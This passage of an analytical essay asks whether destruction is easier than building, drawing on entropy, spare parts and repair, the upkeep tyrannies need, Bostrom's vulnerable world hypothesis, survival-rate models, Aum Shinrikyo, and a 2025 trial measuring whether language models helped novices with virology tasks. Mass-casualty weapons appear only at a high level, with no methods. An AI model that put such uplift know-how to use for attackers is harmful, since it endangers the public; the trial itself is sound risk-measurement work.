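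| Burning London or rebuilding it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driving into a crowd or rescuing as many people | Not always | Not always | Usually | No | Yes, since chances to rescue are rare |
| Spreading smallpox or eradicating it | Yes | Unclear | Only for someone who already has the virus | Yes | Yes |
| Destroying a city with a nuclear weapon or rebuilding it | Yes, once the weapon exists | Probably | No | To fire it, but not to develop it | Unclear |

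The best-supported version of the claim is that destroying is faster than building, which is mainly what Gould meant. A fast attack leaves other people little time to stop it, though they may have decades to repair the damage.

The argument about small groups depends more on how many people destruction requires, and how skilled they must be, than on how fast it happens. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima destroyed most of the city in seconds, but designing it took thousands of people at Los Alamos. A small group could do the same only if it got hold of a finished weapon, or if technology replaced most of those people. Gould's claim that science enlarges the effects of destruction does not show that a small group could do this, because a weapon can become more powerful without becoming easier to make.

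If "easier" means that there are more ways to succeed, the claim is about probability. This meaning is the closest to the comparison with entropy. But having more ways to succeed doesn't always make an attack cheap or simple. A power station may have a thousand weak points, but an attacker would have to get past the same fence to reach any of them.

### Targets that are hard to destroy

In 1943 American planners reasoned about German industry much as Persson and Savulescu do about the house of cards. It depended on ball bearings, and factories in one town, Schweinfurt, made around half of them. On 14 October the Americans sent about 290 bombers against the town and lost 60. They damaged the factories badly, but the Germans used up stocks, imported bearings, redesigned machines to need fewer of them and moved production elsewhere. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found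 no evidence that the attacks on the bearing industry had measurably affected essential war production.

Copies also protect against permanent loss. On 10 May 1933 Nazi students in Berlin burned thousands of books, including works by Sigmund Freud. Freud's works survived because people had copies elsewhere. The students also burned much of the library of the Institute for Sexual Science, which they had looted a few days earlier. Some of its records existed nowhere else and were lost permanently.

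Living populations are even harder to destroy, because the survivors reproduce. Heat or disinfectant can destroy smallpox virus in minutes, but eliminating all of it in circulation took a decade, and India alone sent out more than 100,000 health workers to search for cases. They had to find every chain of infection, since any one they missed could have started the disease again. Even so, smallpox was a fairly easy target, because it infects only humans and usually causes a visible rash.

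Humanity would be hard to wipe out, because people live far apart and a few thousand survivors in one place could be enough to start again.

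## What the comparison with entropy supports

People who think destroying is easier than building often appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. In statistical physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a system's large-scale state. Counting arrangements is the useful part of the comparison, and it gives better reasons to expect destruction to last than to expect a small group's rule to last.

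### Counting arrangements

A bottle of air at a given temperature looks the same from one minute to the next, while its molecules pass through an enormous number of positions and speeds. Physicists call a complete description of the molecules a microstate, and the large-scale condition a macrostate. If *W* microstates are compatible with a macrostate, its entropy is

*S* = *k* ln *W*

where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. The physicist Daniel Styer (2000), in *Insight into entropy*, describes finding the entropy as simply counting. Because of the logarithm, two identical bottles have twice the entropy of one, although the number of arrangements is *W* × *W*. Ludwig Boltzmann's tombstone in Vienna bears the formula, though he never wrote it down himself, according to Uffink (2024), in *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical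 Physics*.

A teaching document from the University of Toronto describes a box holding two white marbles and two black ones, with two marbles on each side. Shaking the box can produce six equally likely arrangements, only one of which has both white marbles on the left. With fifty marbles of each colour, the sorted arrangement is one of about 10<sup>29</sup>, so in practice it would never come up by chance.

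An isolated gas drifts towards the macrostate with the most microstates for the same reason. Collisions between its molecules keep moving it from one microstate to another, and nearly all the microstates it can reach belong to that macrostate. It could return to an unusual macrostate, but for any visible amount of gas that would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Counting arrangements may not fully explain the drift. The philosopher Roman Frigg, on his research page *Statistical mechanics, thermodynamics, and reduction*, rejects attempts to explain it just by saying that nearly all microstates are typical. At the least, something has to move the system from one arrangement to another, and larger objects, unlike molecules, don't move unaided.

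Thorough shuffling will almost certainly ruin a sorted pack of cards and will almost certainly never sort a shuffled one. A pack of 52 cards has 52 factorial possible orders (52 × 51 × 50 and so on down to 1), which is more than 8 × 10<sup>67</sup>. If a sorted pack is one in which each suit is together and runs from ace to king, only 24 of those orders are sorted, one for each way of ordering the four suits. Someone who had shuffled once a second since the universe began would have produced fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> orders, according to Harvey Mudd College's *Did you know that whenever you shuffle a deck of cards*.

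But a sorted pack in a drawer stays sorted until somebody takes it out. In *Shuffled Cards, Messy Desks, and Disorderly Dorm Rooms*, the chemist Frank Lambert (1999) argued that large objects have no tendency to scatter by themselves and that an outside agent always has to move them. People would need huge cranes and trucks to spread the stones of the Great Pyramid across Egypt. The pyramid has lasted 4,500 years and a sandcastle lasts an afternoon, though both are very unlikely arrangements of their material. Counting possible arrangements shows where random changes are likely to lead, but not how often those changes happen.

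### What the analogy claims

*The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a short 2016 essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, applies the counting to anything people find useful. Pinker, who reused part of the essay in his book *Enlightenment Now*, says the useful states of a system are "a tiny sliver of the possibilities", so a random jiggle or a blow from outside will probably make it less useful. Wind, waves, seagulls and children will flatten an abandoned sandcastle because far more arrangements of the grains don't look like a castle than do. He also quotes the Texan politician Sam Rayburn as saying that any jackass could kick down a barn, but only a carpenter could build one.

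Stated exactly, the analogy is this:

- Of all the ways to arrange a system's parts, only a tiny share work.
- An undirected change is no more likely to produce a working arrangement than any other.
- So an undirected change to a working system usually damages it, and an undirected change to a broken system almost never repairs it.

The claim about repair is more secure than the claim about damage. A random change to a heap of rubble will almost certainly leave a heap of rubble. Styer (2023), in *Addendum to "Entropy as Disorder"*, compares high entropy to membership of a club with lax rules, whose members can behave in many ways and still belong. Rubble is similar because almost any arrangement of the bricks counts as rubble.

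A small change to a working system, however, leaves it much as it was, so it may still work. One misprint does not make a novel unreadable. Pinker's claim that any disturbance will nudge a system towards uselessness is true of large disturbances, and of small ones that add up because nobody corrects them.

### Spares and repair

The machine with 100 essential parts, each 99 per cent likely to last the year, also shows how much repair matters. The general rule for such machines, which David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, applies to whole civilisations, is that a system needing all of its *N* parts fails with probability

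1 − (1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *F*<sub>*N*</sub>)

where *F*<sub>1</sub> is the first part's chance of failing, and so on. With a 1 per cent chance for each part, the whole fails about 10 per cent of the time if it has 10 parts, and over 99 per cent if it has 500.

Over a longer period, spares without repair do little good. The table gives the chance that the 100-part machine runs without a break.

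| Arrangement | One year | One hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| No spares | 37% | Practically zero |
| Spares, but no repairs | 99% | Practically zero |
| Spares, with failed parts replaced once a year | 99% | 37% |
| Spares, with failed parts replaced once a month | 99.9% | 92% |

A machine can be broken in more ways than it can work, but this makes breakdown likely only if the machine lacks spares and repair. Spares alone only postpone the breakdown. The machine lasts a century if someone replaces each broken part before its spare breaks too, and more frequent checks improve its chances.

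These figures assume that parts fail independently. Suppose a flood also has a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying the whole workshop, including the spares. The machine with monthly repairs then has about a 34 per cent chance of lasting a century, down from 92 per cent. More spares in the same workshop wouldn't help, but a second workshop on higher ground would.

Manheim thinks civilisation is becoming more like the flooded workshop. An old family farm depended on the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals. It could often borrow from its neighbours, and its troubles were mostly separate from theirs. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialised chips and distant servers, so one fault can stop many farms at once. He proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost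 certain.

Manheim's hypothesis requires that people keep choosing efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as food or transport. It also requires that resources never become so plentiful that robustness is easy to provide, and that at least some failures remain hard to foresee. Manheim points out that computer networks are not fragile in this way, because engineers designed them to keep working when components fail, but he adds that such designs protect only against the faults engineers expected. That worry is reasonable, but it makes his hypothesis a prediction about what people will neglect, which counting arrangements cannot establish. People also learn from partial failures where they needed spares.

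### Why entropy does not measure damage

Dropping a cup ruins it but hardly changes its thermodynamic entropy, because the pieces contain the same molecules at the same temperature. Pouring in hot tea doesn't damage the cup but raises its entropy far more, by roughly 30 joules per kelvin if a 300-gram cup warms by 40 degrees.

Lambert argued that shuffling cards does not change their entropy either. Entropy increases in the dealer, whose muscles turn chemical energy into heat. Even if each order of the pack counted as a microstate, the pack's entropy from shuffling, *k* ln 52!, would be only about 2 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per kelvin. Warming a gram of water by one degree adds more than six billion billion times as much entropy.

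Entropy also doesn't depend on how messy or violent something looks. Smashed ice in a bowl looks more disorderly than the water it melts into, but Styer notes that the water has the higher entropy. Styer's *Is Entropy Disorder?* (2015) also gives figures for several kinds of destruction. When iron rusts, the combined entropy of the iron and oxygen falls, but the entropy of the surroundings rises by more. When petrol burns, the entropy of the chemicals falls by about 20 per cent, calculated at room temperature, whether the petrol is moving a car or exploding in a Molotov cocktail.

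Calling entropy "disorder" has encouraged the mistake. Styer (2019), in *Entropy as Disorder*, traces this usage to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who used the word in 1882 when writing about gases, where it fits fairly well. The American historian Henry Adams then extended such ideas to civilisation. In a 1909 essay he claimed to calculate, from a rule of physical chemistry, that human thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. In *Disorder* (2002), Lambert complained that entropy had become the "scientific" explanation for everything from drunken parties to the decline of society.

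"Disorder" is also a matter of opinion. Styer found one critic who saw deliberate disorder in a Jackson Pollock painting and another who, six years later, saw a strong basic structure in the same painting. His main objection is that the word makes people think about a single arrangement, while entropy is a property of a whole class of arrangements. In poker, the royal flush of hearts is as likely as any particular worthless hand, but players remember it because the rules put it in a class of only four hands.

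Somebody has to decide which arrangements of a city or machine count as working. In *Entropy and Disorder?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that many microscopic arrangements would give his brain its present volume and temperature, but far fewer would let it do what it does. The count therefore depends on which property one chooses. Physicists do count arrangements, using fixed properties such as energy and volume, so Schwarz goes too far when he concludes that nobody should explain entropy this way. But he is right that usefulness is not one of those properties.

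In *Falling Into Place*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2012) describes many kinds of entropy, one for each standard of order. This is harmless if readers remember that only the thermodynamic kind is governed by a law of physics. The counting argument about working systems is ordinary probability. It may well be right about a particular system, but to establish that, one must show how rare the system's working arrangements are and what moves it from one arrangement to another.

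### Sunlight and natural selection

The second law applies to isolated systems, and the Earth is not isolated. It absorbs sunlight and emits infrared radiation into space with almost the same total energy, but in about twenty times as many photons. The outgoing radiation carries away far more entropy than the sunlight brings in, so order can increase on Earth while total entropy keeps rising. Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment now*, accepts this and adds that people who build structure in their bodies and homes have to increase entropy elsewhere, for instance as waste and pollution.

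Tooby considers this answer correct but incomplete, because a supply of energy allows order without explaining it. The Moon also receives sunlight, but it has no life. Living things on Earth copy themselves with random errors. Most errors that affect reproduction impair it, as the counting argument implies. But organisms with harmful errors leave fewer descendants, and those with the occasional helpful error leave more. Random errors can therefore improve a population even though they usually harm the individuals in which they occur. Tooby calls natural selection the only known counterweight to the loss of functional organisation.

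Selection of this kind needs many copies, so that the failures can disappear while the rest carry on. Farms, companies and cities are numerous enough for something similar to happen to them. For example, people copy the methods of a successful farm, and a bankrupt one closes. A single worldwide civilisation has no others to take over if it fails, so it has to rely on people noticing damage and repairing it deliberately. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't prevent such repair while the Sun supplies energy.

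### Attackers who choose their targets

Boltzmann's formula works only when all the arrangements are equally probable, as the mathematics magazine *Plus* explains. For other cases physicists use a more general version,

*S* = −*k* Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

in which *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of arrangement *i*. Equal probabilities are a fair assumption for marbles in a shaken box, but a poor one for the work of a saboteur.

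The machine with 100 parts and a spare for each has 200 components. A vandal who smashed one component after another at random would need, on average, about 18 blows to destroy both copies of some part and so stop the machine, while a saboteur with the plans would need two. Spares that work well against accidents may therefore give little protection against somebody who knows where they are.

Acting deliberately can therefore make destruction much easier than the counting argument suggests, but it also makes building easier. A carpenter building a barn chooses where each plank goes, so the vast number of ways to arrange planks badly hardly slows the work. In a contest between attackers and defenders, the number of broken arrangements matters much less than what each side knows and can reach. The counting argument is better suited to accidents, which is what Persson and Savulescu use it for.

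### Destruction as skilled work

Some kinds of destruction also depend on an unlikely arrangement. The plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had 32 explosive charges around a metal core, and they had to go off almost simultaneously to squeeze it evenly. Otherwise, the explosion would have been far smaller. Most ways of assembling the parts of an atomic bomb produce something that does not work, so the counting argument applies to the weapon as much as to the city. It also applies to a conspiracy, which can fail because one member is late, makes a careless mistake or talks to the police.

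Destroying a city without such a weapon can take a great deal of labour. After the Warsaw uprising of 1944, the Germans expelled the remaining inhabitants, and special squads spent about three months burning and blowing up buildings without facing resistance. By January 1945 some 85 per cent of the city's buildings were in ruins, including those damaged in earlier fighting.

Poles then rebuilt the Old Town within about a decade, although the buildings would never have reassembled by chance. They used surveys that architects had hidden during the occupation and the detailed street views that Bernardo Bellotto had painted in the eighteenth century.

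### Why ruins last more easily than rulers

A ruined city stays ruined without upkeep, because almost anything that wind, rain and frost do to it leaves it a ruin. Rebuilding it takes people with materials, energy and knowledge. The counting argument for permanence is therefore about as strong as it can be if a catastrophe has killed everyone. If builders survive, as they did in Warsaw, the argument implies only that rebuilding will take work.

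A tyranny needs upkeep. Millions of people can behave in countless ways, and they all obey one ruler in only a tiny share of them. Soldiers have to report for duty, officers have to pass on orders, officials have to collect the taxes that pay for both, and somebody has to take over when the ruler dies. Suppose a regime depends on ten such things, each has a 99 per cent chance of holding in any year, and nobody repairs what fails. The regime has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting one year, but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a hundred.

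Nicolae Ceaușescu had ruled Romania since 1965, with one of the most feared secret police forces in Europe. Protests began in the city of Timișoara on 16 December 1989. On 22 December the army changed sides and he fled the capital. Three days later a firing squad shot him. Almost all of his buildings, files and weapons were still there, but people had stopped obeying him.

Persson and Savulescu, who stress that good things need upkeep, also think a world worth living in is probably harder to maintain than one that is worse than non-existence. Even if they are right, it does not follow that a terrible regime is easier to maintain than a good one, because neglect produces hunger and cold, not obedience. People in a tyranny may live badly without any effort from the ruler, just as a famine can continue without administrators, but keeping power over them takes constant effort, such as staffing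 prisons with guards on every shift.

Regimes do repair themselves. Rulers replace officers they distrust, set up rival security services to watch one another, and name their heirs. This can greatly extend their time in power, just as monthly repairs extended the life of the machine. The Ottoman dynasty ruled for about six hundred years. But a lost war can be the equivalent of the flood, emptying the treasury, breaking the army and discrediting the ruler in the same month. The Ottomans lost their empire after the First World War. Anyone who believes that a tyranny could last for ever has to explain who would keep making repairs, and why those people would never die, quarrel or change their minds. This problem explains the interest in machines with digital error correction, which can find and fix random faults in stored instructions.

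The decay of a regime does not guarantee that anything better will follow. A free and prosperous society is also an unlikely arrangement, so people who bring down a tyrant may get a civil war or another tyrant unless they can build the institutions they want. What the regime destroyed may stay lost. The Qin dynasty, which unified China in 221 BC, ordered the burning of the other states' historical records in 213 BC. The dynasty fell seven years later, but about a century after that the historian Sima Qian was still lamenting the loss of those records, most of which have never been found.

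## How a small group could do irreversible damage

A group that only wants to destroy needs the means to do enough damage once. It does not have to stay in power afterwards, because ruins last without upkeep. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if such means became common. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning a mixture of good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

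### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in this condition while three things are true:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes.
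- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems of coordination, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He thinks the only general protection would be much more intensive policing and much stronger global governance.

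Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people), or a fall of more than half in the world's output that lasts over ten years. As a share of the population, those deaths would be more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. Most people would survive, so the hypothesis could be true even if every such disaster were reversible. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

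Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, instead discovers a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard can hardly persuade other physicists to keep the secret without telling them what it is. If the American government closes every physics department, researchers will guess why, and scientists abroad will make the same discovery. Once bombs have destroyed a few cities, governments may confiscate glass and batteries, but plenty will remain. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance, while in the pessimistic one, societies break up into warring factions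 until nobody can build a bomb any more.

Bostrom says that people cannot uninvent a technology. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge suggests that this claim is too strong for real nuclear weapons. But a bomb that was easy to make would need hardly any tacit knowledge, so how to make it would be much harder to forget.

He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Bostrom's example |
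|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it | Easy nuclear weapons |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first is safe |
| 2b | A great many people gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Much worse global warming |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and its users cause devastation by accident | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

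Global warming takes millions of people to cause, but a few leaders could start a nuclear war, and a few scientists could cause a catastrophic accident. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But even excellent scientists miscalculate. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American weapons scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a nuclear reaction.

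The more damage a weapon does each time it is used, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a world where five people with modest skills could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

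### How many people would try

Suppose a million people have the means to attempt mass destruction, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. On average there would be one attempt a year. The chance that nobody tries in a given year is 0.999999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one attempt is about 63 per cent. Over ten years it is more than 99.99 per cent. If only a thousand people had the means, the chance over ten years would be about 1 per cent.

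These are attempts, not successes. If one attempt in a hundred worked, the million people would cause one disaster a century on average.

One in a million is a round number, but the record of airline pilots suggests that it is not absurd. Any airline pilot could kill everyone on board, and between 1994 and 2015 about five appear to have done so deliberately, although investigators disagreed about some of the crashes. If there were around 200,000 airline pilots in a typical year, that is roughly one in a million a year. Most of these pilots were probably suicidal and not trying to kill as many people as possible, so the share who would kill a billion must be much smaller. But airlines screen their pilots, so the share may be higher among people nobody has screened.

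Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, and that no punishment would deter them. That would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, far more than the several hundred cities with at least a million inhabitants.

He also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take one, a hundred or ten thousand. If the number needed could lie anywhere across five powers of ten, each equally likely, halving the number of attackers would change the outcome in only about 6 per cent of cases, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten.

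### Sotos's model

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied similar arithmetic to the survival of civilisations. In his model, *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and *P* is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. If they act independently and the first use always works, the chance that civilisation is still going after *y* years is

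(1 − *P*)<sup>*Ey*</sup>

Civilisation has an even chance of surviving for about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. When *E* × *P* is small, this product is approximately the hazard rate, the chance that a surviving civilisation falls in the next year.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos put *E* at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how many people might one day have comparable means through biotechnology, he searched a database of medical research for articles on genetic techniques. Those published from 2008 to 2015 listed about 1.56 million authors' names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more articles. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives civilisation a median survival time of 3.8 years if each of these 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance of ending it each year. If the weapon cost $1 billion, only 2,755 people and families could afford it,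 and the median would rise to 251 years.

The arithmetic is right, but the model uses a high estimate of the number of capable attackers. Sotos uses the number of authors in the database to estimate how many people could exploit a technique that nobody has yet described, and he says that far fewer people engineer organisms today. He also means *E* to include only people who can both make the weapon and deliver it widely enough to end civilisation. Nobody has shown that even one scientist could do both, and better defences would lower the number further.

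Sotos claims that his model gives the best case for any average value of *P*. This is correct if *P* varies because some people are more dangerous than others, but wrong if the doubt is about whether such a weapon is possible at all. With a hazard rate of one in a thousand a year, civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If the rate is instead equally likely to be zero or two in a thousand, the average is the same, but the chance rises to 57 per cent.

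### Well-meaning people who misjudge

Sotos's *P* covers folly as well as malice. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why mistakes become more likely as more people are able to act alone, even if everyone means well. Suppose that several scientists have made the same dangerous discovery. Each will publish it only if he or she judges that publication would do more good than harm, but each judgement contains a random error. If the true value of publishing is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each scientist has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the value is positive. The chance that at least one of *N* scientists publishes is

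1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>

which is about 50 per cent for four scientists and 97 per cent for twenty. In effect the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. The three philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits sent to Australia in 1859, partly to hunt. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland, and Australians have never been able to get rid of them.

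The calculation assumes that people judge independently and act without consulting each other, but sometimes they do consult. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its dangers, and they kept to this until they met at Asilomar, California, the following February.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They concede that such a rule might have done more harm than good in the past, because dissidents, inventors and whistleblowers also act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasises this concession. The point is strong for ordinary initiatives, whose failures people can usually correct, but weaker where one failure could be permanent, since a long run of earlier successes would not make up for it.

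### The argument from large networks

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks fears of a lone destroyer are mistaken because the more powerful a technology is, the more people it takes to turn it into a weapon, and the more opportunities society has to stop them. Pinker uses the same argument in *Enlightenment Now*. The plotters would need rare skills, and they would all have to want the same terrible thing and keep quiet about it. Such a network is hard to assemble and easy for the police to penetrate. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of giving the plot away, five people have a 77 per cent chance of keeping it secret, and a hundred have less than 1 per cent.

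The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, fits the argument that large projects are hard to keep secret. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and the Soviet Union had spies inside it despite wartime security. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits the argument badly. It employed tens of thousands of people in breach of a treaty the country had signed in 1972, yet foreign governments knew little about its size until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Police can infiltrate a large network if they want to, but the Soviet police had no reason to, because the state ran the programme.

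Kelly's rule also works better for developing a technology than for using it. Thousands of people had helped to build the internet by November 1988. That month Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers on the network. He said he had not meant to do any damage. Administrators had most of the machines working again within days.

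The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, also doubted that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to cause mass destruction. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a reason not to rely on the record so far. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so a single fire could consume the whole landscape. Nobody would suspect this until they understood the chemistry, and after that almost anyone could start such a fire.

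Some people argue that if a disaster were that easy, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while somebody who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. He adds that the danger depends on circumstances as well as the laws of physics. For example, whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immunity people already have. His planet shows that an easy method could exist without anyone knowing, but it isn't evidence that one exists here.

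### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is a good test of both views, because it had money, scientists and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who preached that the end of the world was near. By 1995 it had around 10,000 members in Japan, more in Russia, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars by most estimates. Members tried for years to make biological weapons and several times released what they had made, apparently without killing anyone. They had more success with nerve gas, which killed eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

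So the apocalyptic residual is real and can include trained chemists and doctors. Bostrom notes that the group sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks it would probably have used them.

Aum's record supports Kelly and Pinker on how hard the work was, since a rich organisation with its own laboratories killed about as many people as one man with a gun sometimes does. But the police did not find the group easy to stop. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son, and the police did not solve the case until 1995. By the end of 1994 investigators had found chemical traces near Aum's compound that pointed to nerve gas. They planned to raid the compound on 22 March 1995, and Aum's leaders ordered the subway attack partly to disrupt the investigation. Luckily, Aum's members lacked skill, but a technology that supplied it would have removed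 that protection.

### A trial with novices

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might supply some of it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little experience of laboratory work, and set them tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Of the participants, 77 were chosen at random to get access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 got only the internet. They all had safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the work or told them which materials to use.

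Four people with the models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), and so did five people without them (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be chance. The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the people with them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without. A larger share of the people with the models also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

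Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a considerable effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

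On the whole this supports Kelly and Pinker, since AI advice did not turn many novices into competent virologists. But five people managed the core tasks alone, with a fully equipped laboratory and only the internet for guidance, so this kind of work doesn't always take a large team. Making a harmless virus is still far short of making a weapon and spreading it. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may help more.

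### From mass death to irreversible collapse

Even a group that killed a billion people might not damage civilisation irreversibly. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans between 1347 and 1351, at least twice the proportion in Bostrom's definition of devastation. Kingdoms, universities and the Church survived, and Europe's population had recovered by some time in the sixteenth century.

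Sotos counts a civilisation as ended once it can no longer send signals to other stars, so survivors who rebuilt their radio telescopes two centuries later would not change the result. He reports an earlier model by J. Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance a year of releasing a disease that kills half the population on average. The population still took a mean of 8,000 years to fall below 4,000, Cooper's threshold for extinction. One likely reason is that each disaster also kills potential attackers. Civilisation would presumably have collapsed much earlier, but people could survive for a very long time afterwards.

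Sienicki and Sienicki, writing about AI, list the steps that separate a dangerous event from a permanent loss. The harm has to spread widely, continue despite every effort to stop it and become a catastrophe for the whole civilisation, and then attempts to preserve or rebuild what is left have to fail. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is one attempt a year, one attempt in a thousand causes mass death on Bostrom's scale, and one such disaster in a hundred leads to permanent collapse. The chance of mass death within a century is then about 10 per cent, and the chance of permanent collapse is about 0.1 per cent. Of the three assumptions, the one with the least evidence behind it is how often such a disaster would lead to permanent collapse.

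### What survivors would need

Recovery would first require people living close enough together to have children and share work. Parfit's hypothetical war, which kills 99 per cent of people, would leave 80 million survivors. That is about as many people as were alive three thousand years ago, although the survivors might be scattered, ill or short of food.

Survivors would also need knowledge. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell, around 1200 BC, most Greeks went without writing for some four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have no prosperous neighbours to learn from. Many millions of books would remain, but tacit knowledge, the kind people learn through practice, would be harder to save.

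Survivors rebuilding after a collapse might have less accessible energy than the first industrial societies had. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and much of the most accessible coal is gone. But surface mines in Wyoming and Germany still hold a great deal, and survivors could use wood, wind and water, and take metal from the ruins instead of smelting ore. A shortage of energy would probably delay recovery without preventing it, though this has never been tested.

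Institutions can take the longest to rebuild. Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants when the empire taxed distant provinces and shipped their grain to the city. After the western empire fell, the population shrank to perhaps 30,000, and it did not reach a million again until the 1930s.

The fragility that Manheim describes would make these needs harder to meet. He regards it as a fifth kind of vulnerable world, in which many useful inventions together leave civilisation liable to collapse, though no single one is a black ball. A small group might then do damage far beyond its own strength by disabling something that everything else depends on. People often make up for the failures of machines, but fewer are able to as automation spreads. This could turn a limited attack into a general collapse and slow the recovery, though survivors could go back to simpler methods.

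The ruined environment that Ord described would be a permanent obstacle to recovery, and conquerors who stay could be another. After 1492, disease and war killed most of the inhabitants of the Americas, and the Aztec and Inca states never returned because Spain ruled in their place. After a worldwide collapse, though, there might be nobody left to conquer the survivors.

Bostrom's easy bomb would block recovery in another way. Survivors would remember how to make it, or physicists would eventually rediscover it, so every new civilisation would face the same danger once it could produce glass and electricity. People might rebuild and collapse repeatedly until some generation found a way to protect itself. A small group could start this cycle by publishing the method, without attacking anyone itself.

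## How a small group could take control and keep it

A group that wants to rule has a harder task than one that only wants to destroy, because it has to stay in power and keep everyone else obedient. In the 1940s, two British writers considered how technology might make this easier. One imagined rulers who could decide what people would want, and the other imagined rulers with weapons nobody else could afford.

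### Lewis and Orwell

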